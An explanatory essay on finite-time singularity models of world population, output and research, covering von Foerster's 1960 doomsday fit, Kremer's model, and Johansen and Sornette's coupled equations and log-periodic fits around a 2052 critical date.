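# Finite-time singularity models of population, output and research, and the critical date near 2050

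## What is a finite-time singularity, and who first fitted one to world population?

A finite-time singularity is a definite date at which a quantity in a mathematical model, or the rate at which it grows, becomes infinite. Physicists know such singularities from the equations of fluids, black holes and breaking materials. Since 1960 a few of them have fitted the same kind of curve to world population, and later to the world's economic output, because for most of recorded history both grew at a percentage rate that itself kept rising. In the best-known attempt, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) put the critical time, when the fitted curve becomes infinite, at 2052, give or take ten years. They took the date as a sign that growth had to change its character around then, not as a forecast of an infinite population, and thought the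 change had probably begun.

### Growth with and without a final date

The simplest model of growth is exponential. Write L for population. If every person adds, on average, the same number of people per year, then

dL/dt = rL,

and the population grows by a constant percentage. Its doubling time never changes: at 2 percent a year it is about 35 years, whether there are a million people or ten billion. The curve becomes enormous, but on any date one cares to name it still has a finite value.

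In the nineteenth century Pierre-François Verhulst added a ceiling, the carrying capacity, to get the logistic equation, dL/dt = rL(1 − L/L_max). Growth is nearly exponential while L is small, then slows, producing an S-shaped curve. The equation works well for fruit flies in bottles and bacteria in dishes, but it worked badly for people. Raymond Pearl and others in the twentieth century proposed a series of ceilings for the human population, and *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* says the population kept growing past each one.

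For centuries, the world's population grew superexponentially, meaning that its percentage growth rate rose over time. In Johansen and Sornette's figures, doubling from 300 million to 600 million took more than 1,600 years. Doubling from one billion (1804) to two billion (1927) took 123 years, and doubling again to four billion (1974) took 47.

One way to get such growth is to let the ceiling move. People invent farming, fertiliser and vaccines, so the carrying capacity may rise with the number of people. Johansen and Sornette suppose that it rises as a power of L, and faster than L itself. The ceiling then stays out of reach, the braking term in the logistic equation stops mattering, and what remains is

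dL/dt = rL^(1+d), with d greater than zero.

The percentage growth rate is now rL^d, which goes up whenever L does. To solve the equation, put everything containing L on one side, L^(−1−d) dL = r dt, and integrate from a starting population L₀ at time zero:

L^(−d) = L₀^(−d) − d·r·t.

The right-hand side is a straight line sloping down. It reaches zero at

t_c = 1/(d·r·L₀^d),

and when L^(−d) is zero, L is infinite. Rewritten in terms of the time remaining, the solution is

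L(t) = [d·r·(t_c − t)]^(−1/d).

So the population diverges as (t_c − t)^(−p), where the divergence exponent p equals 1/d. The critical time t_c depends on the starting population L₀ as well as on the growth law, and a world that started with more people would reach it sooner. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity "movable". Since rL₀^d is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the product of d and the current growth rate.

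With d = 1, growth is hyperbolic and follows dL/dt = L²/C, where C is taken here to be 200 billion person-years. The solution is L = C/(t_c − t), so the number of years remaining until t_c is C/L.

| Population | Growth per year | Time to double | Years until t_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 100 years | 200 |
| 2 billion | 1% | 50 years | 100 |
| 4 billion | 2% | 25 years | 50 |
| 8 billion | 4% | 12.5 years | 25 |

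Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings go on for ever, but their lengths, 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, add up to only 200 years. (The real population passed 8 billion growing far more slowly than 4 percent.)

A singularity can occur while the population is still finite. Johansen and Sornette give the example of a curve that obeys L = e^(tL), which reaches a value of about 2.72 at its critical time, where its slope becomes infinite.

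### How to tell whether a growth law has a date

Only some kinds of superexponential growth end in a singularity. The power laws above do so for any positive d, however small. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for whether growth ends this way. The paper is about feedback in AI research, but the mathematics holds for any quantity whose growth depends on its own size.

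Suppose dL/dt = f(L), with f always positive. To climb from L to L + dL takes a time dL/f(L). Add up those small times from today's value to infinity:

t_c = ∫ dL/f(L), from L₀ to ∞.

If the integral converges, its value is the time left until the population becomes infinite. If it diverges, the population stays finite at every date, however fast it grows.

- For f = L², the integral is 1/L₀. It is finite, so there is a singularity.
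- For f = L^1.01, it is 100/L₀^0.01. This is finite too, though the wait is long. A population growing at 2 percent a year today would have 5,000 years left, against 50 years under the L² law.
- For f = L log L, the integral is log(log L), which rises without limit as L does. It diverges, extremely slowly, and there is no singularity.

If a population L grows at a rate proportional to L log L, it grows as a double exponential, meaning that the logarithm of L rises exponentially. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, so the growth is superexponential, but L is finite on every date. Ord thinks such a law is plausible where each member of a group contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the group's size, as might happen if people benefit only weakly from one another's work.

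If a population grows from one billion to ten billion, its percentage growth rate rises by about 11 percent under L log L, which has no singularity, but by only about 2 percent under L^1.01, which has one. The order reverses only at values of L far beyond any that a demographer will observe, and the integral that determines whether there is a singularity depends on those values. Ord concludes that no measurement over a finite stretch can confirm or exclude a singularity unless one already has strong grounds for assuming a particular form of f. Growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months may look like the approach to a singularity, but that pattern would never produce one if it simply continued.

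A fitted date therefore always depends on both the data and an assumption about the curve. The first people to fit such a curve to world population stated their assumption openly.

### Doomsday, 1960

Heinz von Foerster was a Vienna-born physicist who had founded a laboratory for biological computing at the University of Illinois. On 4 November 1960, he and two colleagues in electrical engineering there, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a short paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

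The three engineers began with the logistic equation, which works for flies. Animals that cannot communicate compete for food and space, so growth per head falls as their numbers rise. Borrowing a term from game theory, the engineers called this an almost zero-sum game among many players. They argued that people are different because they can communicate and so can form coalitions. In the limit, the links between people become so strong that humanity is a single player in a two-person game against nature. A larger population then makes a stronger coalition, so growth per head rises with population.

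To put this into an equation they let growth per head be proportional to some power of L, a power they expected to be weak. That is the law dL/dt = rL^(1+d) again, and its solution has a t_c, which they named "doomsday". The data had to supply the numbers. They collected 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, a span of about a hundred generations, and threw out those that seemed merely to copy one another. A least-squares fit gave

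L = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically deviated from this curve by 7 percent. The exponent was 0.99, with a stated error of 0.009, so the growth was practically hyperbolic. Growth per person therefore depended strongly on population, rising almost exactly in proportion to it. For 1960 the formula gives about 2.8 billion people, while the actual population was about 3 billion.

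The authors playfully calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in each ruler's time. Run backwards, the formula gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is conceivable, and a single person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors took the second result as a sign that their assumption that humans communicate with one another loses its meaning in the deep past. It is also a reason to be cautious about extending the fitted curve beyond its data into the future.

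Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date was a joke. The date does match the 1960 paper's result, since it rounds to 2026.87 as a decimal year. But the paper gave an error of 5.5 years on either side, so the fit allowed anything from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2032, too wide a range for the day of the week to mean anything. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, wrongly write that the 1960 paper did not explicitly state its errors.

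It is hard to tell whether von Foerster and his co-authors believed in their doomsday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced him to the public as the latest person to warn of extinction, armed with "earnest and scholarly equations". In the paper itself, he and his co-authors mocked the pessimists who feared famine. Technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, so they were confident that it would do so for three more, and that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". They then changed tone, arguing that because people now shape their own surroundings, humanity need not wait for nature to stop its growth and could build a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady. Which level people chose mattered less than keeping to it. This meant roughly halving the birth rate, to families of a little over two children, which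 the authors expected to be extraordinarily difficult.

Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that it was tongue-in-cheek, meant to show how hopeless it was to treat population as stationary and to press people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. Rocha also finds in the paper a cybernetic argument that self-regulating systems can't be predicted by extrapolating from their past. That seems a generous reading, since the paper calls for regulation more than it forecasts any. But Rocha is right that the authors did not expect the curve to continue all the way to the singularity. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, read the paper similarly, as saying that a pattern that had lasted for centuries was about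 to give way to a radically different one.

Cohen concludes that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, in which growth per head can only rise as the population grows. In the paper's text, smaller families appear as a policy that somebody would have to bring about by law or taxation. Von Foerster and his co-authors do not seem to have considered that couples might choose smaller families unprompted, and within a few years.

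### The demographers object

*Science* published three responses and a reply in March 1961, then a letter from Ansley Coale, a leading demographer, in June. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, Coale wrote that most demographers had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and his colleagues answered that fertility and mortality might be enough to describe a fruit fly, but that human growth depends on something more, which their equation was meant to show. They added that a physicist might be able to help if Coale still found the mathematics confusing.

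The critics were rude, but they had real objections, which Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues summarize as the exotic forecast, the lack of a model behind the formula, and the formula's suspicious simplicity. The lack of a model is the strongest objection. The coalition argument gives a reason for growth per head to rise with population, but not for it to rise as a power of population, and the predicted date came from that power law. The fit could show which power had held up to 1958, but not whether any power law would hold afterwards. Simplicity is a weak objection, because with three adjustable numbers the formula stays within about 7 percent of population estimates spanning two thousand years, though many of those estimates must be rough.

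The two camps also differed in how they made forecasts. Demographers split a population by age, region and stage of development, project each part and add up the results. Physicists often prefer to project the total directly. Johansen and Sornette defend this with the example of materials under stress, which give off small bursts of sound as tiny cracks open. Studying each burst does little to predict when the whole piece will break, but combining all the bursts into a single measure works much better, because the final break comes from the cracks acting together. The example supports projecting total population directly if the parts of a population also act together.

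Social scientists have doubted that humanity acted as one player in a game against nature. Korotayev and Malkov, who are sympathetic to hyperbolic models, concede that the inhabitants of Tasmania, Hawaii and the Kalahari in the year 1000 in no sense did so, and they criticise the modellers for never answering this objection. They reply that most people did live in one connected zone. Cereals, cattle, the plough, the wheel and iron spread across North Africa and Eurasia over a few millennia, and by the end of the first millennium BCE a belt of broadly similar farming societies stretched from the Atlantic to the Pacific. Tasmania had around 4,000 inhabitants, too few to affect the total. This argument supports a weaker claim than von Foerster's, because inventions can spread without anyone forming a coalition, and shared inventions may be enough for the equation to hold.

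### Why physicists take the singularity seriously

Work of this kind now belongs to econophysics, which applies the methods of statistical physics to economies and societies. Much of its outlook comes from the study of phase transitions. Near a critical point, a material's properties change as a power of the distance from that point. The exponent depends only on a few general features of the system, such as its number of dimensions, so very different substances follow the same curve. A physicist who finds population growing as a power of the time remaining to some date recognises this form and is inclined to regard the date as a critical point.

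In that tradition, an infinite value is a useful fault in the model. Johansen and Sornette describe singularities as mathematical idealisations that do not occur in reality but signal a change of regime. The equation omits something that is negligible for most of the history but decisive near t_c, so the real curve must depart from it before then, and finite size and friction round off the peak. Ord likewise treats the date as an upper limit, before which some effect missing from the model must take over.

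The analogy is limited because physicists can take a material through its critical point repeatedly and measure it on both sides, whereas world population has approached its critical date only once. The fitted equation also can't describe what happens after that date, since the hyperbola C/(t_c − t) gives a negative population for any t later than t_c.

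## How can coupled growth of population, capital and research reach a singularity?

Von Foerster and his colleagues had an equation for population but no economic mechanism behind it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one by combining two older ideas. Malthus assumed that technology limits population, because people multiply until income per head falls to subsistence. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon held that more people means more inventors. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and one person's use doesn't leave less of it for others, so progress depends on the total number of inventors.

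### Subsistence and invention

In Kremer's simplest model, output depends on technology A, labour L and a fixed amount of land. With the quantity of land set at 1,

Y = A·L^(1−q),

where q is land's share of output, which he puts at a third at most. Income per head is Y/L = A·L^(−q). It rises with technology and falls as more people crowd onto the same land. Population adjusts at once to keep income per head at the subsistence level ȳ, so

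A = ȳ·L^q.

If q is a third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. In terms of growth rates,

(1/L)·dL/dt = (1/q)·(1/A)·dA/dt.

Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and new ideas build on old ones in proportion, so

dA/dt = B·L·A,

where B measures research productivity per person. Technology therefore grows at the rate BL. Putting this into the line above gives

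dL/dt = (B/q)·L².

This is the hyperbolic law again, with the constant C equal to q/B. If a world of 10 million people grows to 100 million, it has ten times as many inventors, so technology improves ten times as fast in percentage terms, and population therefore does too. The world then adds a hundred times as many people each year. Johansen and Sornette use a production function in which technology multiplies labour, which changes only the constant in front of L².

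The exact square depends on the assumption that ideas build on old ones in strict proportion. Kremer relaxes this with a more general research equation from the economist Charles Jones,

dA/dt = B·L^γ·A^θ.

When θ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth in technology as knowledge accumulates. Since A is proportional to L^q, the growth rate of population is now proportional to L^(γ − q(1−θ)), and a singularity occurs whenever that exponent is positive. For example, suppose each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology, however much is already known, so that γ = 1 and θ = 0. If q = 1/3, the growth rate still rises as L^(2/3), and population becomes infinite at a finite date.

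Population data alone can't determine both γ and θ. If γ were 0 and θ were 4, people would contribute nothing to research, technology would accelerate by itself, and population would follow the same hyperbola. Kremer excludes this case because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and with θ = 4 that doubling would have made it grow eight times as fast. He gets θ = 0.4 and γ = 1.2 by combining the historical pattern with productivity growth of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent in modern research-intensive economies. These values depend on treating the postwar decades as a steady state, but they suggest that the hyperbola is compatible with ideas becoming harder to find.

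### A million years of population data

To test the model, Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BC, when about 125,000 members of *Homo erectus* were alive, to 1990. He divided the period into 37 intervals and regressed the average growth rate in each on the population at its start. Annual growth was 0.524 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires, and accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Its slope corresponds to C = 191 billion person-years, close to the 179 billion that von Foerster's group had found.

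| Start of period | Population | Observed growth per year | 0.524 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line fits well between 1500 and 1900. Around 5000 BC, population grew about thirteen times as fast as the line implies, but this barely affects the regression because both rates are tiny. The discrepancy does matter if a single hyperbola is meant to describe all of history. Starting from the 4 million people of 10,000 BC, a hyperbola with C = 191 billion would take almost 48,000 years to reach its singularity.

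Kremer got similar slopes when he dropped everything before 200 BC (0.537) and when he used two other sets of population estimates (0.497 and 0.522), though a third set, with only five data points, gave 0.816. He argues that random errors in the estimates bias the slope downward. If historians underestimate the population in some year, growth from that year looks too fast, and a low population appears to precede rapid growth.

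Kremer also compared regions that had different numbers of inventors and could not exchange ideas. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World, and later isolated Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had better technology and denser populations by 1500. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania had between 0.018 and 0.074, and lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates a 1 in 120 probability that the regions would rank in the same order by technology as by land area by chance.

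That calculation treats size as the only systematic difference between the regions, though they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the gaps between them. It requires about 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people to get from the density of 10,000 BC to that of the Old World in 1500, more than six times the slope in the regression. Even then, it gives the Americas only a sixth of their actual density. The evidence supports a link from population to invention much better than it supports any particular value for the strength of that link.

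The Tasmanians also lost techniques their ancestors had used, including making bone tools, but in the equations above, A can never fall. Kremer notes that if knowledge could decay, small populations might stagnate or die out, so perhaps only a population that was already large enough could reach a singularity.

### Adding capital and a research sector

In Kremer's simple model everybody invents now and then, and nobody needs equipment to do it. Johansen and Sornette wanted a model in which capital mattered too, and in which the same date would apply to the population and the economy. They took one from a textbook by the economist David Romer. It has four variables, L, K, A and Y, and two sectors. One sector makes goods and the other does research and development (R&D). A fixed fraction a_L of the labour force and a fixed fraction a_K of the capital stock work in R&D. The rest make goods:

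Y = [(1−a_K)·K]^α · [A·(1−a_L)·L]^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.

Economists call this form, with each input raised to a power and the results multiplied, a Cobb–Douglas function. Because α and 1−α add up to 1, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2^α, about 1.26 if α is a third. The goods sector uses the whole stock of knowledge, and so does the R&D sector, which produces new knowledge at the rate

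dA/dt = B·(a_K·K)^β · (a_L·L)^γ · A^θ.

People save a constant share s of output and turn it into capital, which never wears out:

dK/dt = s·Y.

These equations contain two loops. In the first, knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. In the second, knowledge raises output, part of which becomes capital, and capital helps to produce knowledge. To complete the model, Johansen and Sornette work through two possibilities for how L behaves.

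### With a fixed population

If L is constant, all the constant factors can go into two numbers, c₁ and c₂, leaving

dA/dt = c₁·A^θ·K^β,

dK/dt = c₂·A^(1−α)·K^α.

With α = 1/3 and θ = 0.5, knowledge would eventually grow as t² if capital were held constant, and capital would grow as t^1.5 if knowledge were held constant. Both are slower than exponential growth, so neither variable would reach a singularity by itself.

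To find out what they do together, suppose that both diverge at a common date, A as (t_c − t)^(−p_A) and K as (t_c − t)^(−p_K), where p_A and p_K are their divergence exponents. The rate of change of (t_c − t)^(−p) is proportional to (t_c − t)^(−p−1). Near t_c, each equation can hold only if the powers on its two sides are equal:

p_A + 1 = θ·p_A + β·p_K,

p_K + 1 = (1−α)·p_A + α·p_K.

The lower equation says that p_A exceeds p_K by 1/(1−α). Substituting this into the upper one gives

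p_A = (1 + β − α)/[(1−α)(θ + β − 1)],

p_K = (2 − θ − α)/[(1−α)(θ + β − 1)].

For both variables to diverge, both exponents must be positive. As long as θ is less than 2 − α, this requires

θ + β > 1.

(If θ is greater than 2 − α, knowledge explodes so violently by itself that capital is still finite at t_c.)

If knowledge and capital both double while labour stays the same, output doubles, so capital grows at the same percentage rate as before. The production of new knowledge rises by a factor of 2^(θ+β). If θ + β is greater than 1, this production more than doubles, and knowledge grows at a higher percentage rate than before. Parker (2019), in *Theories of Endogenous Growth*, a guide to the textbook, states the condition in terms of "produced" inputs, those the economy makes itself. Growth is self-limiting, self-sustaining or explosive according to whether doubling the produced inputs less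 than doubles, doubles or more than doubles the production of knowledge. The exponent γ does not appear in the condition because the economy in this version does not produce labour.

Now add β = 0.7 to the example, so that θ + β = 1.2. The exponents are

p_A = 1.3667/(0.6667 × 0.2) = 10.25,

p_K = 1.1667/(0.6667 × 0.2) = 8.75.

Output is proportional to dK/dt, so its exponent is 9.75, one higher than capital's. Capital grows about 430-fold each time the time left before the singularity halves. The time left equals output's exponent divided by its current growth rate, so at a given growth rate, a larger exponent means a later singularity. If output is growing at 3 percent a year, the singularity is 325 years away. With β = 0.52 it would be 2,950 years away, and with β = 0.5 there is no singularity, only ordinary exponential growth.

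The numbers in this example are illustrative, and whether a singularity occurs depends on whether two exponents that are hard to measure add up to slightly more or slightly less than 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a related condition in a more general setting, which is that technological and economic feedback must together overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

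Economists can call growth "explosive" even when it does not lead to a singularity. Parker notes that the growth rate rises for ever if the labour force grows exponentially at a steady rate and θ + β is exactly 1. In that case, labour, knowledge and capital are still finite on every date. A singularity requires either θ + β above 1 or a population that responds to growth.

### With a population that grows along with capital

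In their other case, Johansen and Sornette let the population respond by assuming that L is proportional to K. Output is then proportional to L^α·(A·L)^(1−α), which simplifies to L·A^(1−α). Since L rises in step with K, and K rises at the rate sY, the equations become

dA/dt = c₃·L^(β+γ)·A^θ,

dL/dt = c₄·L·A^(1−α).

Matching powers as before gives

p_A + 1 = (β+γ)·p_L + θ·p_A,

p_L + 1 = p_L + (1−α)·p_A.

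In the lower equation p_L cancels, leaving

p_A = 1/(1−α).

Knowledge therefore has an exponent that does not depend on how research works. The reason is that the growth rate of L is proportional to A^(1−α), and any variable diverging as a power of t_c − t has a growth rate proportional to 1/(t_c − t). Knowledge must diverge at exactly the speed that produces this. The upper equation then gives

p_L = (2 − θ − α)/[(1−α)(β+γ)].

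The 2001 paper gives this exponent without the factor (1−α) in the denominator. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, have the correct version. A simple case is enough to choose between the two. Let θ = 1 and β + γ = 1, so that dA/dt = c₃·L·A. Dividing one growth equation by the other gives

dL/dA = (c₄/c₃)·A^(−α),

so that, once both variables are large, L is proportional to A^(1−α). The growth rate of L is proportional to A^(1−α) too, and therefore to L. This is dL/dt proportional to L² again, whose exponent is 1. The corrected formula gives (1−α)/(1−α) = 1, as it should. The 2001 formula gives 1−α, or 0.75 with the value of α = 1/4 that Hüsler and Sornette use in their own example.

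They also solve the two equations without assuming a power law in advance. Dividing one by the other and integrating gives

A^(2−α−θ)/(2−α−θ) − L^(β+γ)/(β+γ) = constant,

in units that make c₃ and c₄ equal to 1. As A and L grow, the constant becomes negligible and A turns into a power of L. Population then obeys dL/dt = rL^(1+d), the law from which Johansen and Sornette started, with d = 1/p_L. So the single-variable law can describe a population whose growth really depends on capital and research, and a good fit to that law is no evidence that population feeds directly on itself.

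Output is proportional to L·A^(1−α), and A^(1−α) diverges as 1/(t_c − t). Output therefore has an exponent exactly one higher than population's:

p_Y = p_L + 1.

Income per head is hyperbolic whatever the research exponents. The formula for carbon dioxide emissions in the appendix to Hüsler and Sornette gives the same result if the effect of cleaner technology is set to zero. If population is also hyperbolic, output should follow 1/(t_c − t)², which can be tested against historical estimates of world output.

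Here are the exponents with α = 1/3, θ = 0.5 and β = 0.7 as before, and with γ = 0.3 for the case in which population grows.

| Divergence exponent of | Fixed population | L proportional to K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, A | 10.25 | 1.5 |
| Capital, K | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| Population, L | none | 1.75 |
| Output, Y | 9.75 | 2.75 |
| Years left if output grows 3% a year | 325 | 92 |

Letting the population grow brings the singularity much closer and removes the condition θ + β > 1. With L proportional to K, any positive β + γ leads to a singularity provided θ is below 2 − α, even if θ is strongly negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one far harder. This is because capital and labour now expand together without diminishing returns. They would grow exponentially for ever at a constant level of technology, and any continuing improvement in technology makes them grow faster than exponentially.

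In Kremer's model, scarce land holds this process back, and research has to be productive enough to overcome that scarcity. The R&D model doesn't include land, and its singularity in this case comes largely from the assumption about population. That assumption needs a better defence than the paper gives.

### Why the variables diverge on the same date

Johansen and Sornette say that the coupling explains why their fits to population and to economic data gave roughly the same critical time. The mathematical part of that claim is right. L cannot become infinite while A is still finite, because the growth rate of L, c₄·A^(1−α), would have been bounded up to that date, and a population growing at a bounded percentage rate for a limited time can only increase by a finite factor.

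If θ is 1 or less, the same argument works in the other direction. The growth rate of A is c₃·L^(β+γ)·A^(θ−1), which stays bounded as long as L does, so A cannot diverge before L. Capital is proportional to L, and output is a product of powers of the other three variables, so both must diverge on the same date. If θ lies between 1 and 2 − α, A's growth equation would allow it to diverge with a finite population, but its divergence would make L diverge at the same time.

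The variables grow at different rates as they approach their common critical date, since each has its own exponent. The date now depends on the starting level of knowledge as well as the starting population.

Almost any set of growing variables that depend strongly enough on one another will diverge at the same time. A shared critical date t_c would therefore be evidence that the variables are coupled, but it would not show that they are coupled through R&D and capital, as in this model.

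### Does population grow in proportion to capital?

Johansen and Sornette present the proportionality between L and K as Kremer's assumption, citing his condition of constant income per head. But that condition links population to output, Y = ȳL, and doesn't involve capital. In the R&D model the two assumptions conflict. If L is proportional to K, income per head is proportional to A^(1−α), which goes to infinity instead of staying at subsistence level.

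Capital cannot keep pace with hyperbolic population growth if income per head is constant and people save a constant share of it. Under those conditions, the growth of capital, dK/dt, is proportional to population L, so K is proportional to the accumulated total of past populations. K stays in proportion to L only if L grows exponentially. If L grows hyperbolically, K rises only logarithmically as the time remaining before the singularity shrinks, and capital per head falls towards zero.

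The singularity does not depend on this mistake. Suppose we keep the R&D model and the constant saving rate but replace the proportionality with constant income per head. With α = 1/3, the Cobb–Douglas function then makes L proportional to K·A². Matching powers with the same research exponents as in the table gives 0.5 for knowledge, 0.95 for capital and 1.95 for population, so all three still diverge on the same date. Output now has the same exponent as population, 1.95, whereas in the other version its exponent was one higher. The treatment of population therefore determines how output relates to population but has little effect on whether a singularity occurs.

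Kremer shows in a footnote how income per head can stay constant while L is proportional to K. He supposes that people accumulate capital until its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit, equals a fixed discount rate. With a Cobb–Douglas function, this makes K proportional to Y, and subsistence makes Y proportional to L. This works because his economy includes land, and better technology supports more people on the same land without raising income per head.

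If capital stays proportional to output, the saving rate must rise as growth accelerates. The share of output that people must save equals the ratio of capital to output multiplied by the growth rate. If capital is worth three years' output, growth of 2 percent a year requires saving 6 percent of output, and growth of about 33 percent a year would require saving all of it. Capital would therefore have to stop growing in proportion to output well before the singularity.

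Neither capital per head nor income per head has been constant in history. A factory worker in 1960, for example, had far more equipment than a Roman farmer. Kremer explains why income per head would rise even in a Malthusian world. Population can grow only so fast, while technology improves faster and faster, so population eventually falls behind and incomes rise. A realistic model therefore needs a rule for how fast population grows at each level of income.

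The assumption that L is proportional to K implies that the growth rate of population is proportional to income per head, because dL/dt is then proportional to dK/dt, and dK/dt is proportional to Y. Korotayev and Malkov take world income per head as about 444 dollars in AD 1, in 1990 prices. By the 1960s it had reached roughly 3,000 dollars, nearly seven times as much. Over the same period, the growth rate of population in Kremer's data rose about 36-fold, so simple proportionality to income is badly wrong over two thousand years.

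Korotayev and Malkov have a better rule. They make population growth proportional to surplus income per head, meaning income above the 440 dollars or so that a complex farming society needed to keep its numbers steady. In data for AD 1 to 1973 they find a correlation of 0.96 between the two. The mechanism they propose is that better food, sanitation and medicine reduce death rates before birth rates begin to fall. Writing S for the surplus per head, they approximate the joint growth of population and income by

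dL/dt = a·S·L and dS/dt = b·S·L,

where a and b are constants. Since both right-hand sides contain S·L, the two variables rise in step, and near t_c each diverges as 1/(t_c − t). Total output, which is L times income per head, diverges as 1/(t_c − t)². These are the same exponents as in the R&D model with θ = 1 and β + γ = 1, and this time they come from a rule about population that has some evidence behind it.

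The R&D model's rule approximates this one fairly well once income is several times the subsistence level, because nearly all income is then surplus. The surplus is only 56 percent of income at 1,000 dollars a head, but 85 percent at 3,000 dollars. However, the link between surplus and population growth stops holding between about 3,000 and 3,500 dollars, as richer people have fewer children. The assumption that L is proportional to K is therefore reasonable only over a narrow range of incomes, which the world crossed within a few decades of the twentieth century.

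## How was the date 2052, give or take ten years, obtained?

The coupled equations imply that population and the economy become infinite on the same date, but that date has to be estimated from data. Johansen and Sornette had 18 United Nations estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1998, along with estimates of world output and six stock-market indices. Their first fits left the date uncertain by decades. They obtained the published date from a later fit, in which they added a wave to the curve.

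### Fitting a plain power law

Johansen and Sornette found that fitting the power law L = b(t_c − t)^(−p) directly to the data gave no clear answer. In this method, a computer chooses b, p and t_c to minimise the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between curve and data. They called the fit "highly degenerate" because many combinations of the date t_c and the exponent p fitted almost equally well. The errors differed by a few percent at most, and the data were too noisy for such small differences to be meaningful.

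The degeneracy arises because a larger exponent can offset a later date. A population that follows this law grows at the rate p/(t_c − t). Growth in 1970 is 2 percent a year if p = 1 and the singularity is in 2020, if p = 1.5 and it is in 2045, or if p = 2 and it is in 2070. In 1770 the three curves grow at 0.40, 0.55 and 0.67 percent a year, and historical population estimates are hardly accurate enough to distinguish these rates.

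So they fixed t_c in advance and plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of t_c − t. On such a plot a power law is a straight line, and its slope gives the exponent. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population. All three lines captured the acceleration, but the later dates matched the recent data better and the early data worse. For world output and the stock indices they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060, and again every date gave a tolerable line. The exponent simply rose with the assumed date. For a world stock index it was 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. (These three numbers are easy to mistake for exponents of world population, which the paper's table does not list.)

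Johansen and Sornette took the logarithm of each economic index before fitting the power law, to reduce the effect of inflation. If the logarithm of an index grows as 1/(t_c − t), the index itself grows as the exponential of 1/(t_c − t), which is far steeper than any power law. They compare their exponents of about 1 for the logarithms of stock prices with the exponent of 1 in Kremer's model, which applies to population itself, not its logarithm.

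Finally they let t_c vary again and added a constant to the formula:

L = a + b(t_c − t)^(−p).

The best fit for population had t_c = 2078, p = 1.9 and a ≈ 0. The same formula gave 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P. With the printed constants, the population curve implies 11 million people in the year 0, when the actual figure was about 300 million. In a least-squares fit to absolute numbers, an error of 300 million people counts the same in the year 0 as in 1998, when it would be only 5 percent of the population. The twentieth-century data therefore determine most of the curve.

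Von Foerster's formula and the 2078 formula both give growth between 1.7 and 1.8 percent in 1970, but their singularities are 51 years apart. Johansen and Sornette accepted that the date was still unreliable, and looked for something in the data that would narrow the range.

### Adding a log-periodic wave

They noticed that the data swung above and below the power law, and supposed that the swings were regular. Their new formula was

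L = a + b(t_c − t)^(−p) + c(t_c − t)^(−p) · cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ).

The last term is a log-periodic oscillation, a wave whose cycles shorten by a constant ratio as t_c approaches. The number c sets its size, ω its frequency and φ its starting point. A cosine repeats whenever its argument changes by 2π, so one cycle ends each time ln(t_c − t) falls by 2π/ω. The time remaining has then shrunk by the factor

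λ = exp(2π/ω),

which is the scaling ratio. With ω = 6.3 the ratio is about 2.7. If one cycle lasts 1,000 years, the next lasts about 370, then 136, then 50.

A wave of this kind could help to locate the singularity because its cycles get closer together as they approach t_c. Sornette and Johansen (2001), defending the method later in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, wrote that the fit can "lock-in" on the oscillations. A smooth power law has no oscillations to guide the fit in this way.

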